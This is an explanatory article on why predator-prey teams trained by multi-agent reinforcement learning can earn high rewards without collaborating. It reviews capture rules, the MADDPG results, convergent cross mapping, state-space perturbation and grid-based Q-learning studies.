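# Why multi-agent reinforcement learning teams can score well without collaborating

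## Predator-prey tasks, team rewards and what counts as collaboration

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in one environment, with each agent adjusting its behaviour to raise a reward. A standard test problem is the predator-prey task, a simulated pursuit in which several predators earn a reward for touching or trapping one or more prey. A high number of catches does not establish that the predators are working together, because it measures only how often some predator reached the prey, and three predators that each chase as if alone can also catch it often. Many observers would still interpret frequent catches as teamwork. The caption to an animation in OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), for example, describes four predators that "learned to team up" against a single prey and earned more reward as a result. That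 description may be accurate for the predators in the animation.

### Learning from a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over a series of time steps. At each step it receives information about the *state* of the environment (here, the positions of the predators, the prey and any obstacles), picks an *action*, such as a move north, and gets a numerical *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

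With several agents, the environment responds to the *joint action*, the combination of actions that all members of the team take at one step. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define the fully cooperative setting as one in which all agents have the same reward function. Under such a *team reward*, every one of the N agents tries to maximize the same quantity:

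$$J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\right]$$

The symbol π with an index is one agent's policy, s is the state at step t, the a's are the agents' actions at that step, and R is the team reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over chance events in the environment and the policies.

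All agents receive the same reward R. Suppose a touch is worth 10 points. When one predator touches the prey, its two teammates also get 10 points, whether they cut off the prey's escape or sat in a corner. Du and colleagues point out that agents can't tell from a single number like this whose action earned it, a problem called credit assignment. A plot of J over the course of training doesn't show how the team divided the work either.

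Whether agents are rewarded individually or as a team affects how they behave. Yong and Miikkulainen (2009), in *Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems*, cite robot experiments by Balch in which individually rewarded agents all learned identical behaviours, while agents under a shared reward learned different ones. But agents can behave differently without collaborating, as when one hunts and the other two stay idle.

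### From surrounding the prey to touching it

*Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (Asher, Zaroukian and Barton, 2018) traces the pursuit task to a 1985 technical report by Benda and colleagues. In the original task, four predators moved on a grid, one square at a time and never diagonally, and had to surround a randomly moving prey on all four sides. The predators followed a fixed algorithm and did not learn. The purpose was to see how different degrees of cooperation and control changed how efficiently they captured the prey. No predator could capture it alone. Where the grid had edges, fewer than four could trap the prey against a wall, but even in a corner it took two.

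Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, date the task to a 1986 publication by the same group and list what later researchers varied: the definition of capture, the size and shape of the world, what the predators can see, whether they communicate, and how the prey moves. These details mattered a good deal. Stephens and Merx had each predator head for the nearest of the four squares next to the prey. The predators could not see each other, so two sometimes headed for the same square and got in each other's way, and the strategy did poorly. Korf instead had each predator move as if attracted to the prey and repelled by the other predators, which spread them around the prey. This worked very well, and Korf concluded that explicit cooperation is rarely necessary in pursuit.

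Haynes and Sen then evolved prey against predators like Korf's and found one that always escaped by running in a straight line on a grid whose edges wrap around. They argued that Korf's predators had depended on prey that moves at random and so stays in one neighbourhood. Stone and Veloso were not fully satisfied with this result either. One predator could block the prey's path while the others closed in, so the failure of re-evolved predators to find such a plan may reflect a weak search or agents that were too simple. Korf called his predators greedy, but the repulsion between them makes each one's move depend on where its teammates are, which many people would call coordination.

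Later researchers moved the task from grids to continuous space. Asher and colleagues describe how a predator in these versions usually has to come within a small distance of the prey or "tag" it. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built a continuous version that became a common testbed. Several slower predators chase a faster prey across a plane with large obstacles. Each collision with the prey rewards the predators and penalizes the prey, and one episode can contain many collisions.

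The change in the capture rule is easy to overlook because the task kept its name. A capture under Benda's rule proves that several predators were in the right places at once, but the touch rule requires only one predator to reach the prey.

### Independent and centralized learners

The simplest way to train a team is to let each member learn alone. Such an *independent learner* treats its teammates as part of the environment, but the teammates are learning too. A predator may learn to drive the prey to the left because a teammate tends to wait there, and then the teammate changes its habits and the tactic stops working. Lowe and colleagues explain that this shifting environment breaks the assumptions under which standard methods converge. It also undermines experience replay, the reuse of stored experience on which much deep reinforcement learning depends, because the stored outcomes reflect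 how teammates used to behave.

They add a small proof about noise. In it, N agents each choose 0 or 1 by a coin toss and are rewarded only if all choose 1. A learner that uses a single trial to estimate how to change its policy gets a useful signal only if that trial is rewarded. The chance of this is one half to the power N, which is one in eight for three agents and about one in a thousand for ten.

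A *centralized learner* learns values for joint actions, or uses all agents' information during training. This removes much of the uncertainty about teammates, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. If each predator has five possible moves, three predators have 125 joint actions and ten have nearly ten million.

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), the method that Lowe and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between the two. Each agent has two neural networks:

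- The *actor* is the policy. It takes in only what its own agent observes and puts out an action.
- The *critic* exists to train the actor. It takes in the observations and actions of all agents and predicts the return that its own agent will get.

During training, the critic's predictions improve, and the algorithm adjusts the actor in the direction the critic predicts will raise the return. Because the critic takes every agent's actions as input, a change in a teammate's policy no longer looks like an unexplained change in the environment. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critics. Each agent has its own critic, so agents with opposed rewards, such as predators and prey, can train by the same method.

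The evidence is mixed on whether centralized learning, which trains a team with a shared view of the game, makes agents play as a team. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in partnership can significantly outperform independent ones on joint tasks, although they may learn slowly at first. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared independent and centralized learners in a predator-prey grid small enough for a table to hold every value exactly. Across different settings of the agents' speed and stamina, centralized learning gave no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when agents could observe everything.

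MADDPG's results differ by task. In another of Lowe and colleagues' environments, a "speaker" knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a "listener" that doesn't know has to go there. Listeners trained with MADDPG reached the target in 84.0% of episodes. Those trained with DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, reached it in 32.0% and tended to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. In this task, the score is good evidence that one agent uses the other, since the listener has no other way to know where to go.

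The predator-prey scores don't support that inference. Lowe and colleagues report that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times, but that comparison changes both the predators and the prey. Against MADDPG prey that were 30% faster than the predators, MADDPG predators averaged 11.0 touches and DDPG predators 10.3. When the MADDPG prey were twice as fast as the predators, the averages were 0.202 for MADDPG predators and 0.298 for DDPG predators. These averages come from only three training runs, so the small differences may mean little. Even a large and reliable lead would not show whether the better predators worked together or were just better at chasing. Researchers who later tested MADDPG predators for coordination found high scores but no coordination that they could measure.

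### Three ways to hunt as a group

*Coordination* is the dependence of one agent's behaviour on a teammate's, beyond what their shared surroundings explain. The definition excludes the effect of shared surroundings because two predators chasing the same prey will move in similar ways, so a simple correlation between their paths would be high even if neither affected the other. *Collaboration* is coordination that improves the team's result. Some researchers use a stricter definition. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, for example, reserves the term collaborative hunting for predators that play different and complementary roles.

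A team of predators can score highly through at least three kinds of behaviour. In *parallel solo effort*, each predator chases as if it were alone. In *coordination through the environment*, each predator reacts to changes its teammates cause in the environment, especially in how the prey moves. In *direct response*, a predator considers its teammates' positions or actions when choosing its own actions.

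Yong and Miikkulainen produced all three in the same task. They used neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks by selection and mutation instead of training them by reinforcement learning. But all members of a team shared one fitness score, much as under a team reward. Three predators hunted one prey on a 100 by 100 grid with edges that wrap around. The prey moved as fast as the predators and always directly away from the nearest one. A single predator could catch the prey by landing on it, and the team had 150 moves.

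To test parallel solo effort, the researchers evolved three predators separately and then put them on the grid together. Each had learned to follow the prey without losing ground, which was the best it could do alone. All three chased the prey in a pack and never caught it.

They then evolved three predators as a team, giving each network only the relative position of the prey. The team solved the task by having two predators drive the prey north while the third stayed in the prey's column and blocked the way, trapping it between them. Because the predators had no information about each other's positions, they adjusted to a teammate only when that teammate made the prey move. This indirect coordination is called stigmergy, a term coined for the way termites respond to the state of a half-built nest.

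Predators on other teams also received their teammates' positions. To test whether they used this information, Yong and Miikkulainen held the prey's position fixed and moved the teammates around. The predator's chosen action changed in 91% of cases, so it was clearly responding directly to its teammates. But these teams took more than twice as many generations to solve the task as the teams without the information, and they coped less well when the prey behaved in unfamiliar ways.

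The teams whose agents had no information about each other plainly collaborated, but by construction they would score zero on this test of dependence. A test that looks only for direct responses would therefore miss their collaboration. A strong response to teammates also doesn't prove that the team benefits.

The line between parallel solo effort and coordination through the environment is also not sharp. Even the three solo predators influenced each other a little, because the prey fled from whichever was nearest and the others then turned to follow. But only the successful team had roles that fitted together, since a blocker is useless without chasers.

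### Tasks that permit teamwork and tasks that require it

Whether a lack of collaboration is a failure depends on the task. Some tasks require collaboration, such as Stone and Veloso's example of a box that takes two robots to push. In pursuit tasks, the capture rule alone does not determine whether the agents need to collaborate, as the following comparison shows.

| Version | What counts as a capture | Prey | Can one predator score alone? |
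|---|---|---|---|
| Benda and colleagues | Predators block every side of the prey | Moves at random | No |
| Yong and Miikkulainen | One predator lands on the prey | As fast as the predators, flees the nearest | No, because a lone predator never closes the gap |
| Lowe and colleagues | Any predator touches the prey | 30% or 100% faster, learns to escape | The rule allows it; the published scores are for teams only |

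In Yong and Miikkulainen's task, one predator's touch was enough to capture the prey, but the predators still needed each other because the prey was fast and ran away. Asher and colleagues expected speed to matter in the continuous version too. They proposed experiments that would raise the prey's speed step by step, but did not report results. They predicted that the predators would shift from competing for a slow prey to collaborating against a fast one. Walls complicate this prediction because they allow a lone predator to corner a prey that is too fast to catch in the open.

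In a wide range of tasks, teamwork helps but isn't required. *Cooperative versus decentralized strategies in three-pursuer single-evader games* shows that when three pursuers chase one evader on a plane, cooperation can cut the capture time by at most half compared with a well-known strategy in which the pursuers decide separately. A team that doesn't cooperate in such a game still catches the evader, but takes longer. This delay may barely lower the team's score if the reward counts catches and the time limit is generous.

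A team whose agents each chase the prey on their own may have missed a joint strategy that would have earned more, which is a failure of training. But if solo chasing earns about as much as any other strategy, the training worked, and an observer who took the score as a sign of teamwork was mistaken.

To tell whether a team's score reflects collaboration, one needs to know what predators can achieve without having learned together. Comparing the team with a single predator doesn't show this. Three predators may catch more than three times as much as one without having learned any teamwork, because a prey that flees from one can run into another. Yong and Miikkulainen's trio of separately evolved predators is a better baseline, since it keeps these lucky encounters and removes only the experience of learning together.

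## Three deep-learning predators that scored well without measurable coordination

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (2018), Barton, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to measure directly whether predators trained with MADDPG coordinate. They compared these predators with two hand-programmed kinds, one that could not coordinate and one that had to. The MADDPG predators earned the most reward by a wide margin, but they showed barely more influence on one another than the predators that could not coordinate.

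### The task and the predators

Three identical predators chased one prey on a flat, bounded plane. The prey's maximum acceleration was 33% higher than a predator's, and its top speed was 25% higher. Barton and colleagues write that this made it extremely difficult for a lone predator to catch the prey, though they report no scores for a predator hunting alone. Whenever any predator touched the prey, all three received the same fixed reward and the prey received a penalty. Each episode began with random positions and velocities.

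The hand-programmed predators mark the two ends of the scale. *Chasers* always accelerate straight toward the prey and ignore each other. *Spring* predators also head for the prey, but they move as if connected by springs, so each one's direction depends partly on its teammates' positions and movements. This design resembles that of Korf's grid predators.

The prey learned with MADDPG in every condition, for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps each. In the Chaser and Spring conditions, only the prey learned, so each kind of predator faced a differently trained prey. The researchers then turned learning off and recorded 10 episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of predator.

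| Predators | How they move | Mean reward per episode | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | Straight at the prey | 1.85 | 1.38 to 2.32 |
| Spring | At the prey, adjusted by spring forces between teammates | 4.29 | 3.63 to 4.95 |
| MADDPG | By a learned policy | 13.70 | 11.86 to 15.54 |

The intervals are far apart, so the ranking is clear, but the size of the gaps is not. Barton and colleagues call these figures log scaled, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the MADDPG predators earned roughly an order of magnitude more reward. A tenfold advantage would appear as a gap of 2.3 on a natural-log scale or 1 on a base-10 scale. The table's gap between the MADDPG predators and the Chasers is 11.85, which on a natural-log scale would mean about 140,000 times as much reward. If the figures are ordinary averages, the MADDPG predators earned 7.4 times as much as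 the Chasers and 3.2 times as much as the Spring predators. The figures seem most likely to be ordinary averages with a mistaken label, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

### Better hunting without teamwork

Predators could outscore Chasers tenfold without working together, because Chasers are poor hunters. They head for the prey's current position, and a faster prey has left by the time they arrive.

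*Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) later tested a better solo predator in a nearly identical task. This "interceptor" ignores its teammates and uses the prey's velocity as well as its position. It heads for the point where the two would meet if both kept going straight, or, if they can't meet, tries to get as close as possible. Over 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, against a prey that had trained with MADDPG predators, three Chasers touched the prey an average of 0.154 times per episode, and three interceptors 1.55 times. Against a prey from a second training run, the averages were 0.144 and 1.44. Anticipating the prey's movement therefore increased touches about tenfold without any response to teammates.

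A MADDPG predator in this task also receives the prey's velocity, so it could learn to anticipate the prey's movement. Interception probably doesn't explain its whole advantage, though. Fernandez and colleagues explain that the curves for all the fixed strategies would look alike on the scale of the learned teams' graphs, so the MADDPG teams evidently made many more touches than the interceptors in the same experiment. The rest of the advantage could come from more skilful solo pursuit, better use of the arena's edges or teamwork.

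Barton and colleagues looked for traces of one predator's movements in the movements of the others. A useful control, which they did not run, would be to train MADDPG predators separately and then put them on one team, as Yong and Miikkulainen did with their evolved predators.

### How convergent cross mapping works

Convergent cross mapping (CCM), which Sugihara and colleagues introduced in ecology in 2012, is a test of causal influence between two time series. It relies on the fact that an influence leaves traces in whatever it affects. If sea temperature affects a fish population, for example, one could partly reconstruct past temperatures from a long record of fish counts. The temperature record would carry no such trace of the fish if they had no effect on the temperature.

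The direction of the test is easy to get backwards. To find out whether predator B influences predator A, one tries to reconstruct B's movements from A's. Barton and colleagues describe the procedure only briefly and don't give their settings, but in its standard form it works like this:

1. **Make lagged copies of A's series.** For each time step *t*, combine A's position with its positions at several earlier steps. With a lag of τ steps and E values in all, this gives the list (a at *t*, a at *t* − τ, …, a at *t* − (E − 1)τ), which summarizes A's recent path.
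2. **Find the nearest neighbours.** Search the rest of the recording for the moments when A's recent path was most like its path at *t*. The usual number is E + 1 moments.
3. **Predict B.** Look up B's position at those moments and average the positions, giving more weight to the closer matches.
4. **Score the predictions.** Do this for every time step and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual positions of B.
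5. **Repeat with more data.** Use longer and longer stretches of the recording and see whether the score rises.

The prediction in the third step is

$$\hat{b}_t=\sum_{k=1}^{E+1} w_k\,b_{t_k}$$

where the *t* with index *k* is the time of the *k*-th nearest neighbour, *b* is B's position at that time, and the weights *w* add up to 1 and shrink with distance.

The word "convergent" refers to the fifth step. If B influences A, a longer recording contains closer matches to any stretch of A's path, so the predictions improve until they level off. Two series can also correlate without influence, for instance because both drift in the same direction. That can produce a score above zero, but the score should not keep rising as the recording gets longer.

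Barton and colleagues define collaboration as the amount of causal influence CCM detects between similar agents. This is broader than the usual meaning because it would also count two predators that keep bumping into each other.

### The partner that did not hunt

The prey creates a problem for this test. If A and B both chase it but ignore each other, A's recent path shows roughly where the prey has been, and the prey's movements show roughly where B is. One could therefore predict B from A quite well, and a longer recording might improve the prediction, even though neither predator affects the other.

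To remove this confound, Barton and colleagues made one predator follow the motion of a double pendulum during the test instead of hunting. A double pendulum is one pendulum hung from the end of another, and it swings irregularly. The prey no longer determined where this predator went, so if its movements still affected the other two predators' paths, they were probably responding to it.

The Spring predators gave a clear positive result, with a high CCM score for the pendulum predator's influence on its teammates that rose as the researchers used more of the recording. For Chasers, the influence was indistinguishable from zero, as expected for predators that ignore each other. The MADDPG predators scored close to the Chasers. Barton and colleagues write that the MADDPG predators' influence "might be marginally stronger", but that the effect is too weak to support strong conclusions. They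 present the scores as curves and report no significance test for the difference.

In their introduction, however, they state flatly that the algorithm does not exhibit coordinated behaviour. The measurements support only the weaker claim that these predators showed no clear coordination under this test. If the test works, that is still enough to undermine the inference from reward to teamwork. The team with the strongest measured coordination earned less than a third as much as the MADDPG team, if the reward figures are ordinary averages. The Spring predators outscored the Chasers, so their coordination probably helped, although the two teams faced differently trained prey.

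### What the test could have missed

Unlike the pendulum partner, the teammates with which the MADDPG predators learned to hunt were also chasing the prey by the end of training. A predator might respond to a teammate that is closing in from the other side but ignore one that swings around aimlessly. The spring forces on the Spring predators, however, act whatever the partner is doing. The Spring result therefore confirms that CCM can detect unconditional dependence between predators, but not that it would detect a response that occurs only during a joint hunt.

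Testing a policy in unfamiliar conditions can help show what it has learned. The same laboratory did this in *Emergent reinforcement learning behaviors through novel testing conditions* (Zaroukian, Basak and colleagues, 2021), training a prey against slower predators and then testing it against faster interceptors. But a predator that fails to react to an unfamiliar partner may never have learned to coordinate, or may have learned to coordinate in a way that doesn't extend to that partner. A more familiar partner would reduce this ambiguity. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses both random partners and partners from other training runs as controls.

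The test episodes were also 80 times longer than the training episodes. Barton and colleagues trained with 25 steps because earlier work had used that length, and tested with 2,000 because CCM needs long recordings. Over 2,000 steps, a chase may reach situations that rarely arise within 25 steps of a random start, and the predators would have had little practice in them. The length itself can't change their behaviour, because their inputs contain no clock. The short training episodes may also have discouraged teamwork, since a joint manoeuvre that takes 40 steps to produce a reward could never be rewarded in training.

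Ten episodes per condition is a small sample. The episodes differ in their starting positions, but Barton and colleagues describe no repeats of the training. Reinforcement learning often produces different behaviour from one training run to the next, so a second MADDPG team might have coordinated more or less than the first. Running more episodes with the first team would not reveal that.

The most serious gap concerns coordination through the environment. In one hunt, two of Yong and Miikkulainen's predators drove the prey toward a third. If one of the drivers had followed a pendulum instead, it would have stopped driving the prey and the pattern would have broken down. CCM would then have detected little influence on the others, even though the original team collaborated well.

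CCM could in principle detect indirect influence, where the prey swerves away from the pendulum predator and the other predators turn to follow the prey. But Chasers always follow the prey, and their score was indistinguishable from zero. Either the prey hardly reacted to the pendulum predator, or the test was too weak to detect influence that passes through the prey. In either case, a MADDPG team that coordinated through the prey could have scored near zero.

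### Later evidence of coordination from the same group

The 2018 test used only the predators' positions. In a 2019 follow-up, several of the same researchers explored the full range of behavioural dimensions in the same kind of pursuit task, again comparing fixed-strategy predators with learning ones. This time they concluded that there was theoretical evidence of true coordination between the learning agents, and they set out to identify the dimensions in which it occurs. The group also used CCM to study how influence between predators changes as a team grows.

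The 2019 result is harder to interpret because the work assumes that predators with a shared goal necessarily coordinate, then looks for a more explicit kind of coordination. Under that assumption, even three Chasers coordinate. *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Fernandez, Asher and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that coordination is "typically ill-defined" in multi-agent tasks and that researchers often use the word to mean success in a cooperative task. It also describes earlier measures of interdependence as a way to confirm that agents had learned to coordinate. The 2018 experiment did not confirm this for its MADDPG predators.

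The group's other approach, *state-space perturbation*, does not use the pendulum. Researchers change only what one predator perceives and leave the hunt itself unchanged. Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher (2024) formally describe the method in *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination*. The group introduced it in 2019 for three MADDPG predators and extended it in 2021 to two reconnaissance agents trying to get past a turret. Yong and Miikkulainen had earlier used much the same idea, holding the prey still and moving the teammates around.

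To test whether predator A responds to predator B, the researchers first record an ordinary hunt. At each time step they take A's inputs, which include its own position and velocity, the relative positions of its teammates and the prey, and the prey's velocity. They add a fixed amount to B's relative position, so that B appears to A in the wrong place for that step only, and leave the other inputs unchanged. Then they feed the altered inputs into A's policy and compare the new action with the original one.

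The shift sizes come from the recorded hunts. The researchers pool the horizontal and vertical distances between all pairs of agents and take the 30th, 40th, 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles. Because the distances have signs, the median is close to zero and hardly moves the teammate. In the turret task, the five shifts were approximately −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, in an arena 2 units wide. The researchers apply each shift horizontally, vertically or in both directions, which with two teammates makes 30 altered versions of every time step for each predator. They discard any version that would put the teammate outside the arena.

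The policy's output is an acceleration, which they convert to a velocity. They then calculate the percentage change in each component of the velocity:

$$\omega_x=\frac{v_x-v_x'}{v_x}\times 100,\qquad \omega_y=\frac{v_y-v_y'}{v_y}\times 100$$

Here *v* is A's velocity in the original hunt and *v′* is its velocity after the shift. The score for one time step is the average of the two percentages. In the predator study, the researchers took the median of these scores for each pair of predators and each size of shift and plotted these medians as a "coordination profile".

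The formula gives extreme values when the original velocity is close to zero. If a shift changes a velocity component from 0.50 to 0.45, the change is 10%. The same difference of 0.05 is a change of 500% if it takes the component from 0.01 to −0.04. Zaroukian and colleagues note that such values tend to occur when a velocity crosses zero, for example when a predator moving right begins to move left. They remove outliers, such as values more than three median absolute deviations from the median, before calculating the summary. This keeps a few steps from dominating the result, but it may also remove moments when a predator is changing direction, possibly in reaction to a teammate.

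Averaging the two components can also hide a change in direction. Suppose a predator is moving at 0.5 both horizontally and vertically, and the shift changes this to 0.3 horizontally and 0.7 vertically. The predator has turned by more than 20 degrees, but the two percentages are 40 and −40, so their average is zero.

A score above zero is also weak evidence on its own. An untrained neural network that takes in a teammate's position will usually change its output a little when that position changes. Showing that training produced the dependence would require comparing the trained predators with untrained ones, or with predators that learned alone. Zaroukian and colleagues describe no such comparison. They also divide one agent's impact on another by the impact in the opposite direction. This ratio indicates which agent has more influence, but it equals 1 whenever the two impacts are equal,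 whether they are strong or weak.

### Whether the results conflict

The later findings don't directly contradict the first one, because the methods measure different things. The 2018 CCM test looked for lasting traces of a non-hunting partner in the other predators' paths. State-space perturbation measures how much a predator's next action during a normal hunt depends on where it perceives a teammate. A MADDPG predator could adjust its acceleration slightly for a teammate at every step while the prey determines almost all of its path. Perturbation would detect that adjustment, but CCM might miss it. Neither method is suited to detecting coordination through the prey. Perturbation, for example, changes only where one predator perceives its teammate and leaves the prey where it was.

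The later work does weaken the blanket claim that MADDPG predators do not coordinate. More plausibly, they respond to each other somewhat, and either the pendulum test was too narrow to detect the response or the response was too small to matter much. The warning about scores still holds, because nobody could have determined the degree of coordination from the reward in any of these experiments.

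The measures of influence can't show whether the coordination helps. An experiment by Fernandez and colleagues comes closer, because it connects a team's make-up with its score. They took two trained teams and had one predator's policy control all three predators. Both original teams, with their three different policies, made more touches than any team of copies. The researchers infer that each predator had learned a different strategy that benefited the team.

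That is better evidence of collaboration than a CCM score, but it has another possible explanation. Copies of one policy may crowd together because they make the same choice in similar positions, and a team of solo hunters with different habits could avoid crowding without having learned to complement each other. The researchers write in their introduction that it is difficult to say definitively that agents trained in this way are specializing or even considering their teammates. The agents may have found strategies that work well whatever their teammates do.

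### Training agents to coordinate

If reward alone doesn't reliably produce coordination, one could reward coordination itself. Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, propose adding a CCM score to the training loss, the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to reduce. The score could serve as a secondary reward or enter the calculation that updates the neural networks. They give no equation, but one simple version would be

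$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\max(0,\;\theta-C)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for the task, C is the CCM score, θ is the desired level of coordination and λ sets how much coordination counts. The agents pay a penalty for coordinating less than θ and gain nothing by exceeding it.

The paper proposes varying this threshold in the predator-prey task. It predicts that at the lowest settings agents would pursue the task at a partner's expense, while at the highest settings their actions would oscillate in response to one another, regardless of what the task requires. For example, two predators could earn an excellent coordination score by circling each other while the prey escapes. The paper suggests that effective coordination probably lies between these extremes.

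They report no experiment, and no study published since appears to have trained agents on a CCM score. CCM would be difficult to use in training because it needs long recordings, while the predators in the 2018 study trained in episodes of 25 steps. The shared prey would also be a confound again, because the pendulum partner that removed this confound can't take part in ordinary training. Predators might then raise their score by following the prey more closely, without responding to each other.

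In *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Barde and colleagues train MADDPG with added objectives that encourage coordination. *Coordination Between Individual Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses standard correlation coefficients to analyse the relations between agents. Correlation is simpler to compute than CCM but more easily affected by shared surroundings.

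Several groups have also rewarded agents for influencing each other. *MAGIC* (2026) illustrates two problems with this approach in a cooperative predator-prey task. A measure of immediate reactions can miss helpful influence that takes several steps to have an effect, and some influence harms the team. The paper proposes measuring influence over several steps and aligning the extra reward with improvement in the task. In the CCM proposal, only the ordinary task loss would discourage predators from influencing each other in ways that let the prey escape.

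## Two predators that caught prey together without coordinating

Barton and colleagues tested one trained team with one measure of influence, so they might have missed teamwork that another measure would detect. Atif and colleagues tested much simpler learners with seven measures. Their predators often closed in on the same prey at the same time, but in nearly every condition the pair gained nothing measurable from hunting together.

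### From the length of the hunt to direct measurement

The study changed a great deal between its first version in January 2026 and its October 2026 revision, which is under peer review. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the agents for 40,000 episodes and reported only the length of the hunts and each side's reward. They took shorter hunts as a sign of better coordination. When predators and prey were equally fast, hunts lasted an average of 24.9 steps between independent learners and 48.6 between centralized learners.

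Other explanations fit the numbers too. For instance, independent predators needed 113.2 steps against centrally trained prey, which the earlier version attributed to a breakdown of coordination among the predators. Prey that were good at escaping could also have prolonged the hunt. The researchers then froze the independent predators after training and let new prey learn against them. At equal speed, the share of episodes in which the predators caught both prey fell from 54.2% to 10.0%. The new prey survived better than the old ones even at the start, when they moved almost at random. The predators had apparently learned to beat the particular prey they trained with, so their short hunts were not even good evidence of general hunting skill.

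The revision, *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trains the agents for 200,000 episodes and measures coordination separately from speed of capture. Before computing any coordination measure on trained agents, the researchers wrote down and time-stamped twelve predictions and the rules for judging them. Their main prediction was that the predators would coordinate little, whatever the learning method. They also recorded two competing predictions about whether centralized learners would coordinate more than independent ones.

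### Two kinds of learner on a grid

Two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 grid with two obstacles or an 8×8 grid with six. At each step, all four agents simultaneously choose to move in one of four directions or stay put. Agents can share a cell, and a predator captures a prey by ending a step in the prey's cell. The captured prey stays in play, and the episode ends after two captures in total or after 200 steps.

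Predators and prey were either equally fast, or one side could move two cells at a time. Stamina was either unlimited or limited. Agents with limited stamina used it up by moving and had to stay put to recover. Each side used one of two learning methods, so the three speed settings, two stamina settings and four pairings of learning methods gave 24 combinations for each grid. The researchers trained each combination ten times, using a different random seed and obstacle layout each time.

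Both methods are forms of Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. The value estimates the return that will follow. After every step, the learner moves the value toward what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next state, *r* is the reward, γ is the discount factor (0.9) and α is the step size (0.25), which sets how far each update moves the value.

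In independent Q-learning (IQL), *a* is one agent's action and *r* is that agent's reward, so each agent stores five values per state. In central Q-learning (CQL), *a* is the team's joint action and *r* is the sum of its members' rewards. The team shares one table with 25 values per state.

A predator lost 5 points at every step and gained 100 whenever it stood in a cell where a capture took place. Two predators that landed on the same prey therefore each gained 100. The learning update also included a small bonus for getting closer to the nearest prey.

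The agents moved at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables. After about 23,000 episodes, they took a random action only 10% of the time. To measure coordination, the researchers switched learning off and ran each trained team for another 500 episodes. They compared the trained predators with random ones hunting the same trained prey. Without this comparison, they might have mistaken an effect of the prey's behavior for coordination. For example, if the prey stayed in a corner, any two hunters would end up side by side.

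### Signs of teamwork that solo hunters can also show

The revision uses seven measures because each can mislead on its own. Five of them bear on whether the predators worked as a pair:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catching together | Share of captures in which both predators are within one step of the captured prey | Two solo hunters chasing the same prey will arrive together |
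| Flanking | How often the predators are on opposite sides of a prey when both are one or two steps from it | Predators that each follow a simple rule can also end up surrounding prey |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's move in the same situation | Both may be reacting to the same thing |
| Partner swap | Extra capture time with a random partner or a partner from another training run | The new partner may simply hunt worse |
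| Pair beats its parts | Captures by the pair beyond what its members' separate skills would add up to | Gains and losses from hunting together can cancel out |

The other two record how often the predators go after different prey and how far apart the prey keep from each other.

Move dependence is the mutual information between the two predators' moves, measured in bits. If the predators always move in the same direction, north half the time and south half the time, seeing one predator's move tells you the other's, and the dependence is one bit. If they move independently, it is zero. Small samples produce some apparent dependence by chance, so the researchers subtract the value they get after shuffling the moves.

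They had hoped this measure would distinguish predators that respond to each other's moves from predators that coordinate through the environment. It did not, because it also rises when both predators react to the same situation without responding to each other. Barton and colleagues had tried to solve this problem of shared surroundings with their pendulum. The revision still reports the measure but no longer uses it to draw that distinction.

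Replacing one predator with one from another training run should slow the hunt if the original pair had developed habits that fit together. But a slowdown would not prove that they had, because each training run had its own obstacle layout and the replays used the original pair's. The replacement may do badly because it never learned to get around those obstacles.

### Whether the pair beats its parts

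The most informative measure asks whether two predators capture more together than their separate abilities would predict. Let *c* be the number of captures per step, *A* and *B* the trained predators, and *r* a partner that moves at random. The researchers take the pair's gain over two random predators and subtract the gain that each member achieves with a random partner:

$$[c(A,B)-c(r,r)]-[c(A,r)-c(r,r)]-[c(r,B)-c(r,r)]$$

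This simplifies to

$$c(A,B)-c(A,r)-c(r,B)+c(r,r)$$

Suppose the trained pair makes 0.10 captures per step, *A* with a random partner makes 0.07, *B* with a random partner 0.06, and two random predators 0.03. The result is 0.10 − 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0. The trained pair catches prey more than three times as fast as two random predators, but may gain nothing from hunting together.

The measure of zero is consistent with each predator catching prey at its own fixed rate, whoever its partner is. If *A* catches 0.055 prey per step, *B* 0.045 and a random predator 0.015, adding these rates in pairs gives exactly the four figures in the example. If the trained pair had made 0.13 captures per step, the measure would have been 0.03, and fixed individual rates could not have explained the extra captures.

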